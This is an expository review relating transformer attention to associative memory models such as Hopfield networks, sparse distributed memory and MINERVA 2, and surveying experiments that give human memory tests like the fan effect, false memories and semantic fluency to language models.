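John Hopfield's network of 1982 is a model of associative memory in which stored patterns are low points in a landscape of "energy". Given a partial or noisy pattern, the network changes its state so as to lower the energy until it settles, ideally at the pattern it was given a piece of. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version for continuous numbers with this energy:

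E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

The network's current state is ξ, and the xᵢ are the stored patterns. The first term lowers the energy of states that resemble a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The slope of the energy at ξ is ξ − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where the wᵢ are softmax weights. A full step downhill subtracts this slope from ξ and leaves Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, which is the output of attention with ξ as the query and each stored pattern as both key and value.

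The match holds for a single update with β = 1/√dₖ. In a transformer, learned matrices must first turn the tokens into queries and stored patterns, and another matrix determines the values. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states the match more narrowly, for one attention head whose matrices leave the vectors unchanged. It adds that softmax makes retrieval only approximate and can cause the network to settle in a state that mixes several memories.

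Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update lands very close to a stored pattern if that pattern is well separated from the rest, meaning that its dot product with itself is much larger than its dot product with any other pattern. The funeral in the example is not well separated, because its dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with the pet's death is 0.8. If a Hopfield network with sharpness 10 keeps updating from the sad cue, as Hopfield networks normally do, it settles on a blend of the two sad memories, with the funeral's weight falling from 0.87 to about 0.64 and the pet's rising to about 0.36.

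Such blends seem to be common in practice. Ramsauer and colleagues found that in trained transformers, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all items, while heads in higher layers averaged over subsets of them. So the proof shows that attention can retrieve cleanly under the right conditions, but many heads blend items instead.

### Sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, from 1988, leads to nearly the same formula in a different way. It has many storage cells, each with a fixed address made of 0s and 1s. To store an item, the memory writes it into every cell whose address differs from the item's in at most d places. To read, it averages the contents of every cell whose address is within d places of the cue. The closer an item is to the cue, the more cells they share, and the more weight the item has in the average.

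Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that the number of cells an item shares with the cue falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the cue. Dividing each item's count by the total gives approximately softmax weights. This requires vectors of equal length, a β suited to the radius d, and enough cells to cover the space. The approximation is best for nearby items. Items more than 2d from the cue share no cells with it and get zero weight, whereas softmax gives every item some weight.

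Trained transformers meet these conditions to some extent. Bricken and Pehlevan found that attention heads had learned values of β between 10 and 25 in translation models that scale all queries and keys to length 1. The sharpness of 10 in the worked example is at the low end of this range. The range lies between the best settings for a sparse distributed memory with noisy cues and with clean ones. GPT-2 doesn't scale its queries and keys this way, so Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer its values, which largely agreed. The agreement is only loose support, because they derived the best settings by assuming that the stored items are random, and learned representations are far from random.

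Kanerva's memory model also fits the wiring of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, which makes attention look more biological. But psychologists don't usually associate the cerebellum with recalling events, and the fit is incomplete. Bricken and Pehlevan note that the model doesn't explain how some cerebellar cells store time intervals. They also note that the mushroom body, a part of the fruit fly's brain, is wired much like the cerebellum. If attention resembles a circuit that flies also have, the resemblance is very unlikely to depend on human writing.

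### A family of memory models

*Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) shows that all these models perform the same three operations: they score the similarity between the cue and each stored item, exaggerate the differences between the scores, and use the results to weight what they return. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) makes a similar comparison with MINERVA 2, the simulation in which a cue contacts every memory trace at once.

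| Model | Measure of similarity | How it exaggerates differences |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Hopfield network | Dot product | It doesn't |
| Sparse distributed memory | Number of differing digits | Cut-off at a fixed distance |
| MINERVA 2 | Scaled dot product | Raises similarity to a power |
| Attention | Scaled dot product | Softmax |

MINERVA 2 is the most relevant model in the table because it is the only one a psychologist built to explain human experiments. Over 35 years it has accounted for results on recognition, category learning and judgements of how often something occurred, among others. Its usual power is 3. Cubing the sad cue's scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.8 gives the funeral about 58% of the total, the beach 12% and the pet 30%. These shares fall between those for attention at sharpness 1 and sharpness 10.

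So attention is mathematically similar to MINERVA 2, a successful model of human memory. This is evidence at the algorithmic level, but it is indirect, because MINERVA 2 is linked to people only through their behaviour. Quite different formulas might fit the same behaviour, and the table shows how easily one model of this kind can be changed into another.

### Keys and values in the brain

In a classical Hopfield network, a cue has to resemble the content it retrieves. Gershman and colleagues, who compare the hippocampus to a book's index, argue that the brain instead has separate keys and values, as a transformer does, with keys suited to telling memories apart and values suited to preserving content. Teuvo Kohonen described a memory of this kind in 1972, long before transformers. It strengthens the connection between a key unit and a value unit whenever both are active at the same time.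 A query then retrieves Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ, which is attention without the softmax. In 1984 Ray Pike used this model to explain findings about human memory.

When people learn overlapping routes, the hippocampus's activity patterns for the shared stretch become less alike, until they differ more than the patterns for different places. This is evidence for separate keys, because it would help an index keep the routes distinct but would make little sense in a faithful record of the places. Gershman and colleagues also cite the finding that people can tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. People might recognize that they have an answer when the question matches a key, before they retrieve the answer itself. But making a question's wording more familiar strengthens this feeling of knowing without improving recall, so people may partly be judging the question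 instead of consulting memory.

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) shows that the retrieval step in a detailed model of the hippocampus and the area next to it can also be rewritten as attention without the softmax. A version with the softmax performs much better on a computer, but the brain might not use one.

Gershman and colleagues call these connections speculative, and their prediction that the divergence of hippocampal patterns should be reversible is untested. They see the parallel as evidence that natural and artificial intelligence are converging. If so, the cause is probably the task of finding the right memory among many rather than training on human text, since much of their evidence comes from animals. These include birds whose hippocampus has a distinct activity pattern for each of more than 100 places where they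 have hidden food.

### Keys and values in the weights

Attention looks up items in the context window. Between the attention operations come feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes:

FF(x) = Σᵢ φ(x·kᵢ)vᵢ

where φ is a simple nonlinear function and the keys and values are weights, which stay fixed once training ends. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that each key detects some pattern in the text, and that its value raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. One key might respond to passages about burials, for example, and its value might favour "grief". According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many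 of these pairs as there are numbers in a token's vector.

The formula for a feed-forward layer lacks the softmax, which makes items compete in attention by forcing their weights to add up to 1. Without it, any number of keys can respond strongly at once, so increasing the sharpness would not produce nearest-neighbour retrieval.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) finds a key-value memory in any linear layer that learns by gradient descent, the standard training procedure. For each training example, the procedure adds to the weights the product of the layer's input xₙ and an error signal eₙ. If the weights started at W₀, the trained layer's output for a new input x is:

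xW₀ + Σₙ (x·xₙ)eₙ

The layer responds as if it compared the new input with every input it received in training and added up the corresponding corrections. This is the strongest sense in which a model given a sad prompt draws on the sad passages it learned from. However, it retrieves the corrections associated with those passages rather than the passages themselves, and the computer stores only the running total of all corrections.

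Gershman and colleagues use this result to simulate forgetting. They trained a small network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and then to tell T-shirts from trousers. After the second round of training, its accuracy on the digits had fallen from about 99% to about 9%. When they amplified the contributions from the digit training, the network could tell the digits apart again without retraining. They compare this to experiments that restore lost memories in animals by activating particular brain cells. But they had to pick out the contributions from the digit training, which the network cannot do itself.

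A model's weights may also store facts geometrically rather than as a lookup table of associations. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a reasoning task that transformers can do, but could not do if they stored only which things appeared together in training. They argue that models arrange facts in a geometry, in which the positions of two things can be informative even if the training data never paired them.

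### What engineers build in and what training adds

An untrained transformer already compares queries with keys and blends the values, but its matrices are filled with random numbers, so the comparisons are not a useful measure of which things are alike. Training makes them useful by adjusting the matrices that turn tokens into queries and keys.

Suppose that, in the worked example, training had produced matrices that removed sadness from the comparison. The sad cue would become (0.6, 0), the funeral (0.6, 0), the beach (1, 0) and the pet's death (0, 0). At sharpness 10, the beach holiday would get about 91% of the weight because it scores highest on travel. The formula is the same, but the sad remark now retrieves a happy memory. A transformer trained on weather records would presumably learn to compare pressure and wind instead.

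The formal match therefore can't show that human data gave language models a human-like mechanism, because the matching part was in place before training. The match fits better with the idea that hard problems have few good solutions. Kanerva was working on the general problem of finding the stored item that best matches a cue, while attention was a practical tool for processing text. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization* points out that the name "attention" was a convenient label for a computation, not a theory of human attention. Human data could still explain why a model treats sadness as a kind of similarity, if it does. To find out, researchers have to study what trained models retrieve and how their representations change with the data.

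Attention scores don't always measure similarity in the ordinary sense. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, a head can learn to match tokens that complement each other, such as a pronoun and the name it refers to. The scores can also be asymmetric, so token A can attend strongly to token B when B would attend only weakly to A. Human associations are asymmetric too, as "mango" brings "fruit" to mind more readily than the reverse, but this is a fairly weak parallel.

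### Perfect records and blended recall

Transformer attention and human memory differ most clearly in the material they search. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports a test of a transformer for the primacy effect, which is people's better memory for the first items in a list. The model was given a list and then had to classify each test item as on the list or not. It made no mistakes, so no primacy effect could be measured. When a test item matched a list item, nearly all the attention went to the match, and otherwise the attention spread almost evenly. The study attributes this to the transformer's access to the raw input, which neither decays nor loses detail. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) observes that language models can recall specific words from many pages earlier, and considers this one reason their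 predictions are growing less like people's.

Some of a transformer's operations can turn different inputs into the same output, so the network is not lossless in the strict sense that you could run it backwards to recover the input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that language models are still invertible in a weaker sense, on the restricted set of inputs they actually receive.

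In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) had people and GPT-2 predict the next word in passages that repeated. Their predictions were similar the first time a passage appeared but quickly diverged once it began to repeat. Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to particular attention heads in a middle layer. When they added a power-law bias that made those heads favour recent tokens, the model behaved much more like people. Anderson and Schooler also found power laws in human forgetting and in newspaper headlines. Training on a great deal of human text had not given GPT-2 a human-like memory for repetition, and producing one required a change to its architecture.

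If Gershman and colleagues are right that human memories mostly persist and people fail to retrieve them, attention and human memory may differ more in access than in storage. But human memory traces record experiences as the person perceived them, seldom word for word. Access can also be unreliable in attention. In a context with 1,000 unrelated keys, each with a score of 0, and a sharpness of 10, a key that matches the query perfectly gets about 96% of the weight. A key with a score of 0.6 gets only 29%, and the irrelevant keys share the rest. People likewise find it harder to recall a word from a longer list, and in both cases a more specific cue helps.

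The other mismatch is in the output. An attention head returns a weighted mixture, whereas a person recalling a list says a single word, such as "table" or "chair", and not something halfway between. A language model does eventually output one token, but only after many layers have mixed information from many places. The memory model MINERVA 2 also returns a blend and needs a further step to produce a single word. Attention's blending therefore differs more clearly from what people report than from theories of how they remember.

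Blending stored items can also work better than picking the closest one when a cue is noisy, because a small error in the cue may change which item is closest. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained attention layers to reconstruct a clean item from a corrupted one, with related examples in the context. The layers learned to take a single step down a Hopfield-style energy landscape, and the resulting blend was more accurate than retrieving any one of the examples exactly.

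The attention formula has no counterpart to the slowly changing mental context that many psychologists use to explain the order in which people recall things. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for one in attention heads that work together, which requires evidence from inside trained models.

### The view that language models think only by association

Associative retrieval is only one part of human thought. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. In association, one mental state triggers another through a stored link, whereas inference moves from premises to a conclusion. They do not argue that models must be associative because they are neural networks. Links between a network's units could implement rule-based reasoning, as links between neurons may in the brain.

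Gottlieb and colleagues identify associative transitions by what can break them. Someone who ate lutefisk, a dish of dried fish, and then vomited may feel sick at the smell of it for years. Learning that there was poison on the fish doesn't help, because reasons don't change the association. It can be changed by extinction, in which the smell occurs repeatedly without the sickness, or by counterconditioning, in which the smell becomes linked to something pleasant. If only these two methods can directly change a transition, Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that it is probably associative.

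They then go through the ways of changing a language model. If a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" continues training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it will lose the link between the two words. They classify this as extinction. If a model stops producing the reply "that's a stupid question" because human raters give it low scores, they classify the change as counterconditioning. Developers can also adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, but this doesn't target any particular transition.

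Gottlieb and colleagues grant that some of what models do in conversation doesn't look much like associative learning. A model may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas after a user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas. Models can also work out a rule from examples in a prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, they can infer that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that people act for a reason only if they believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change, so what the user says cannot become the model's own reason.

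This answer is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a model can hold beliefs only in its weights. The context window also holds information that affects what the model says. A person who hears a phone number and forgets it a minute later presumably believed it in the meantime, and a model might hold a belief for the length of a conversation in the same way. The classification of training is also so broad that further training on a book of arguments against a claim would count as extinction or counterconditioning, however good the arguments were and however the model came to use them.

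Some philosophers reject the sharp distinction between association and inference. Cameron Buckner describes lions that have learned that giraffes, which are normally too dangerous to hunt, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a lioness judges that a new giraffe is stuck because the scene resembles earlier ones, Buckner counts that as a simple form of inference. On this view, comparing a cue with stored cases, as attention does, could be a step towards reasoning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that the wider dispute over whether models have human-like capacities or only match patterns comes from deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

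If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, a language model could still associate a funeral with a father's death, as the dinner guest did, but it could not do what she might do next, such as using her age at the time to work out which winter he died.

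## Memory tests from psychology given to language models

Researchers can give language models many of the memory tests that psychologists give people. Some tests put the material to be remembered in the prompt, so they test how the model uses its context window. Others, such as naming as many animals as possible, test what the model learned in training.

### Better scores and different mistakes

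In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating strings of digits, retelling a short story and describing routes on a memorised map. With ordinary instructions, every model scored close to the maximum on every task. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all nine models could repeat strings of up to 20. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people answered after the material had left their screens, whereas a model can still attend to everything in its prompt, much like a person taking the test with the list in front of them.

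Telling the models to behave like human participants made no difference to digit span, and reminding them that human memory is limited helped only a few of them. Giving GPT-5.4 five participants' answers to a task made it more human-like on that task but not on others. The models' training data presumably included a good deal about the limits of human memory, but training on it didn't give them those limits.

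Wang and colleagues then had each model write the material into at most four labelled notes and answer from the notes alone. Four is a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in mind. This limit brought the scores much closer to human ones, especially on short-term tasks, but the mistakes still differed. When people got a string of digits wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models that had only the reminder about human memory, because those models tended to repeat the whole string with a digit or two changed in the middle. Models working from notes often stopped early instead. These differences are evidence against people and models using the same algorithm, even where their scores agree.

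The repeated-text experiment by Vaidya and colleagues shows that such a difference can appear abruptly. They showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, and stopped now and then to ask for the next word. On one passage, people's accuracy on each word correlated with GPT-2's at 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each repetition, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after seeing the passage once. The first presentation alone could have suggested that people and GPT-2 use their memory of a text in similar ways.

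Vaidya and colleagues added a recency bias to GPT-2 and fitted it on one passage. The bias carried over to the other four passages, but it made the model's predictions slightly less human-like on first presentations and less accurate on new text. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap has not closed in newer models. Other researchers have tried building forgetting into training, partly to predict reading times better.

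### The fan effect

Suppose you learn that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the bank, the lawyer is in the school and the nurse is in the museum. You will probably take longer to confirm that the lawyer is in the park than that the nurse is in the museum. The number of facts you have learned about a person or place is its fan, which here is three for the lawyer and one for the nurse. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson found that a higher fan makes people slower to accept sentences they have studied and to reject sentences they haven't.

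Anderson's theory of cognition, ACT-R, explains this as competition between facts for activation. Thinking of the lawyer activates every fact about the lawyer, and the more facts there are, the less activation each one gets. The strength of the link from a cue to a fact is S − ln(fan), where S is a constant and the fan is the number of facts linked to the cue, so every doubling of the fan weakens the link by the same amount.

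Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, were the first to look for the fan effect in language models. They gave two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, a list of 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", then measured the probability of the answers "present" and "absent" for various pairings of person and place. When a pairing was not on the list, both models were less sure of "absent" if the person appeared in more of the sentences. When the pairing was on the list, the number of sentences containing the person or place had no significant effect. But SOLAR was surer that a pairing was absent when the place appeared in more of the sentences.

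Roberts and colleagues also tried a version that relied on what models had learned in training. The prompt listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether another bird was on the list. Mistral and SOLAR were less sure that a bird was absent when it was a typical one than when it was unusual. Roberts and colleagues compare this to searching a deck of cards, where you might overlook a common card but would surely notice a strange one. Four other models, including Llama-3, showed no significant effect.

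This is a partial match at best. People show the effect both for sentences they have studied and for those they haven't, and the human studies measured time rather than probability. Roberts and colleagues also excluded answers below probability thresholds they chose from their own results, which makes the size of the correlations hard to trust.

A larger test produced a similar pattern. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had GPT-4.1 study 980 pairs of made-up objects and places, with fans from 1 to 20. They then asked it about each of those pairs and about 980 false pairs that recombined the same objects and places, and repeated the experiment five times with new names. GPT-4.1 accepted 97.0% of the studied pairs at fan 1 and 98.8% at fan 20, but it accepted 16.9% of the false pairs at fan 1 and 52.5% at fan 20.

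Two human studies cited by Cao and colleagues partly support the comparison. In the 1983 study, people's false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, while correct acceptances did not consistently fall. In the 1977 study, false alarms rose from 3% at fan 1 to 7% at fan 2, but correct acceptances also fell, from 98% to 90%. The model's false alarms rose as they did in both studies, but its correct acceptances did not fall, which matches only the 1983 study.

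The pattern also helps to choose between explanations. If ACT-R described GPT-4.1, a higher fan would weaken the evidence that studied pairs are old. Cao and colleagues measured that evidence by the log odds of "old" against "new" in the model's output. As fan increased, the log odds rose from about 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs, and rose much more for false pairs, from about −4.7 to 0.

Models such as MINERVA 2 predict a rise for both true and false pairs, because they calculate familiarity by adding up a test item's similarity to everything in memory. Suppose that a test pair has a similarity of 1 to a stored pair if both parts match and 0.5 if one does, and that MINERVA 2 cubes the similarities before adding them. At fan 1, a studied pair scores 1, and a false pair scores 0.25 because it half-matches two stored pairs. At fan 20, the studied pair scores 5.75 and the false pair 5, so a fixed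 cut-off that accepts true pairs at fan 1 will also accept false pairs at fan 20. The sum raises both scores equally, whereas in GPT-4.1 the false pairs gained more. But it fits the results better than ACT-R does, and it is consistent with the mathematical similarity between MINERVA 2 and attention.

Earlier questions also interfered with answers to later ones. GPT-4.1 answered all the questions in one growing context, and its false alarm rate rose from 12.7% in the first batch to 64.9% in the last.

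### Six other memory effects

The fan effect was one of seven that Cao and colleagues tested. Their main experiments used lists of about 32 to 40 sentences placing people in locations, and lists of related words. They count five effects as matches to human memory, with reservations about the last, and two as mismatches.

| Effect | People | GPT-4.1 | Verdict of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
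| List length | Recall worsens as the list grows | Recognition worsens as the list grows | Match |
| List strength | Repeating one item leaves recognition of the others unharmed | Little or no harm to the others | Match |
| Fan | Recognition worsens as fan rises | Accuracy falls from 99.1% to 91.5% between fan 1 and fan 2 | Match |
| False memories | People often "remember" a related word that was not on the list | Accepts 11.4% of such words | Match |
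| Generalisation | People accept new items that fit the gist | Accepts some, but sometimes sticks too closely to the examples | Partial match |
| Nonsense words | Memory is worse than for real words | Accuracy falls only from 99.4% to 96.8% | Mismatch |
| Position in the list | Recall is best for the first and last items | Perfect at every position | Mismatch |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The match on list length rests on comparing the model's recognition with people's recall. Cao and colleagues themselves note that in human recognition the effect shrinks or disappears once experimenters control for things like attention and delay, so the model's decline is arguably a difference from people. Calling the nonsense-word result a mismatch may be too harsh, because the model accepted fewer studied items and more false ones when the words were meaningless, as people do, though the effect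 was weaker in the model.

The false-memory test uses lists that Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott published in 1995. People study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later misremember "sleep", a related word known as a lure, as being on the list. GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other words it hadn't studied (11.4% against 5.3%), so meaning had some influence on its errors. It recognised every word it had studied. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure. On this evidence, false memory is a weak effect in one model. The same effect provides much of the evidence for human-like generalisation, because accepting a lure counts towards both.

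The perfect scores at every list position also reveal little, because a test without errors can't show where errors would fall. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had to memorise 20 simple facts, it did better on the first and last ones, as people do. The paper argues that the model learns such properties from the statistics of text, and that they don't follow automatically from the architecture. If so, this would be one of the few memory effects that researchers can attribute to human data.

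### When stored facts compete

A language model can also retrieve text from an external store, and some retrieval systems come very close to nearest-neighbour search. DPR, for example, turns the query and every stored passage into vectors and returns the passage whose vector has the largest dot product with the query's. *The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared DPR and two other retrieval systems with 112 people, who studied 60 sentences of the lawyer-in-the-park kind and then judged whether each of 120 sentences was old or new.

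People's accuracy fell from 91.2% at fan 1 to 82.4% at fan 2 and 71.8% at fan 4, while DPR's fell from 94.1% to 76.3% and then 58.2%. Similar competitors raised false alarms from 8.2% to 23.1% in people and from 12.4% to 41.3% in DPR. People did best on the last item in a list of 20, while DPR did best on the first.

People and the retrieval systems did different tasks, so their results are hard to compare directly. People saw whole sentences, while the retrieval systems received only a person's name and had to rank one particular sentence about that person first. When several sentences are about the same person, the name alone gives little reason to prefer one of them. The difference in results may still mean that people have some protection against interference that plain nearest-neighbour retrieval lacks. Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest that people may attach distinctive details of the occasion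 to each memory.

Guo, Wu and Yiu model d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells old items from new, as falling in proportion to ln(fan). They report slopes of 0.41 for people and 0.67 for DPR. But they also report that people's d′ fell from 2.84 at fan 1 to 1.67 at fan 4, which implies a slope of about 0.84, so the raw accuracies are a better guide than the fitted slopes.

HippoRAG came closer to people than DPR did, with a reported slope of 0.44. Its designers modelled it on the theory that the hippocampus works as an index, so any likeness to human memory probably comes from its architecture.

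Interference can also arise when a new fact replaces an old one. Suppose a user tells an assistant they want gluten-free meals and later says they now prefer Mediterranean food. The assistant may still answer "gluten-free" when asked for the user's current preference, even though the newer statement is in its context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Context Changes* by giving a variable one value after another and asking for the latest.

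Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on long prompts in which the variable's value never changed. On prompts of the same length with many changes, it began to make errors, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o stayed accurate through more changes, but with 256 old values in the prompt, it returned one of them in 32 of 36 trials, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini got all 36 right.

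Newer models often failed on a harder version, in which they had to follow 2,048 dependent operations in a log from a warehouse or a software project. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though nine of Opus's 22 failures occurred because it ran out of room to answer. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt stated the final state. Because the logs require working through a long chain of changes, the errors may come as much from reasoning as from memory.

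Psychologists would call the simpler failure proactive interference if it happened in people. Guo, Fang and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't compare human and model failure rates. They found that the current value was still available inside the model. When Qwen gave an old value, a simple classifier that read the model's final layer still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. This resembles Gershman and colleagues' view that people forget mainly because they can't retrieve memories they still have.

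The cause seems to be that attention blends the current value with the old ones. If the current value gets three times as much attention as each old value, it has 75% of the attention when there is one old value, but only about 27% when there are eight. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for length. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining. A person with the conversation in front of them would presumably look for the last mention of the value.

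### Naming animals

A simple test of memory for things learned long ago is to name as many animals as you can in three minutes. People tend to name animals in groups, such as pets, then farm animals, then sea creatures, and they pause longer between groups than within them. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, compared this to an animal looking for food. A bird does best to leave a bush when it is finding berries there more slowly than its average for the whole area. People seem to switch categories at about the point when names come to mind more slowly than their average for the whole test.

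Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, compared 681 lists of animals from people with 2,285 from four Llama-3 models. The rates at which each category of animal followed each other category had a correlation of 0.70 between people and models. People switched category at 55% of steps and the models at 40%, so the models stayed in each category longer. The procedure helped the models a little, because each of their lists began with the first word of a human list.

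*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) found less similarity between people and models. It compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how far apart in meaning successive animals were, how predictable the sizes of these steps were, and how widely the whole list ranged. People's steps were larger and less predictable in size than those of any model, and their lists ranged more widely. The researchers also ran the models at eight temperature settings. Some settings matched people on one measure, but none matched on all three.

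Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, looked for foraging inside small open models. At each step, they translated a layer's activity into words, took the 25 strongest, and counted how many were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models they could examine this way, the count predicted switching better than the number of animals left in the category did. They also found directions in the models' activity associated with switching, and steering along these made switches more or less frequent.

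That is better evidence than lists alone, because it shows that something inside the models tracks the state of the search and affects what they do next. It is still unclear whether the models forage in the sense Hills and colleagues meant. A model that has learned that lists rarely repeat items will lower the probability of each animal it has already named. Once it has named the obvious pets, most of the remaining probability will be on other kinds of animals, so it will switch to those without comparing the value of staying and leaving.

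Psychologists also have difficulty inferring how people search their memory from the animals they name. One theory is that people use one cue to search within a category and a broader cue to move to another. Another is that they move at random through a network of associations, in which related animals have many links to each other and few to the rest. Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a Path Dependent Account of Category Fluency*, point out that both theories predict the same pattern of switching. *Predicting and Explaining Human Semantic Search in a Cognitive Model* (2017) reports that a simple random walk over a network built up gradually as words are learned can reproduce the basic timing of human answers. The pattern of human answers therefore doesn't show which method people use, and a model that produced the same pattern could be using either method or neither.

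### New words and remembered examples

People can turn adjectives they have never seen into nouns, just as they turn "available" into "availability" and "selfish" into "selfishness". They might follow a rule, such as adding "-ness" after "-ish", or draw an analogy with similar words they remember. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tested which of these better describes how GPT-J forms nouns.

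The study used 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". Neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared in GPT-J's public training data. The study compared GPT-J's choices with those of two established models of human word formation, one based on rules and one on stored examples. The example-based model finds known words that sound like the new one and bases its choice on the nouns they form, giving more weight to words that sound more similar. Each model had two versions, one that counted every known word once (by type) and one that counted every occurrence of a word in the training data (by token).

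Every version made the same predictions for adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", which each nearly always take one particular ending, so these words couldn't separate the explanations. Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either ending. For these, the example-based model that counted every occurrence matched GPT-J most often, on 68.8% of the "-ive" words and 70.3% of the "-ous" words. The best rule-based versions matched it on 66.2% and 65.7%. The difference was statistically significant for "-ous" but not for "-ive".

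For the invented word "pepulative", GPT-J chose "pepulativeness", although the rule for words in "-tive" and a count of similar known words both predict "pepulativity". One of the known words most similar to it is "manipulative", and the training data contained "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

Tests with real words gave stronger evidence. If GPT-J used a rule for regular endings such as "-ish", its confidence should be the same for common and rare nouns formed with them. Instead, its confidence was higher for the common nouns with all ten endings tested. This suggests that GPT-J keeps some record of individual words even where a rule would be enough. The finding also fits the mathematical result that a trained layer responds as if it compared a new input with every input it was trained on.

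People also seem to form new words by analogy, but they apparently rely on which words they know and largely ignore how often they have met each one. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose endings for the same invented words. The example-based model that counted each known word once matched their choices best, agreeing on 76% of the "-ive" words and 64% of the "-ous" words. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, although far more capable, agreed on only 44% and 40%.

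The training task may explain the difference. Training penalises a model for every word it predicts wrongly, so a word that occurs a thousand times influences the weights far more than one that occurs once. In the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, suggests that models' failure to think as abstractly as people probably helps explain why they need so much more language to learn from.

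### What a matching score leaves open

Many of the best-known memory experiments are described in the text that models learn from. The false-memory lists have been in print since 1995, and many articles and textbooks explain which missing word people tend to remember. A model might accept "sleep" because it has learned that people do, or reject it because it has learned that the list leaves the word out. So GPT-4.1's few false memories and the open models' perfect rejections are both weak evidence of how the models retrieve words.

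New materials reduce this problem. Cao and colleagues generated fresh names for their large fan experiment, and Hofmann and colleagues could search the training data to confirm that their adjectives were new. But a model might still recognise a familiar kind of memory test from its design, even when the items are new. Instructions failed to give models a human digit span, which suggests that such recognition often has little effect, but it could matter more in tests where models score further from the maximum.

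The wording of a test can change which mechanism a model appears to use, even when its accuracy stays about the same. On one test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it answered freely or chose from a list of options. Old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it answered freely, but 29.4% when it chose from the list. For this reason, Hofmann and colleagues averaged their results over 12 different prompts. In the sentence tests, Cao and colleagues used different prompts for the open models than for GPT-4.1, which makes it harder to attribute differences in the results to the models themselves.

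Sampling is also a problem, because psychologists compare groups of people who differ from each other, whereas a hundred answers from one model differ mainly because of chance and the temperature setting. To get more variety, Paris-Colombo and colleagues asked their models to play people in 30 different occupations, so their results also depend on how well the models play these roles. Cao and colleagues ran the open models with no randomness, so each condition produced a single result.

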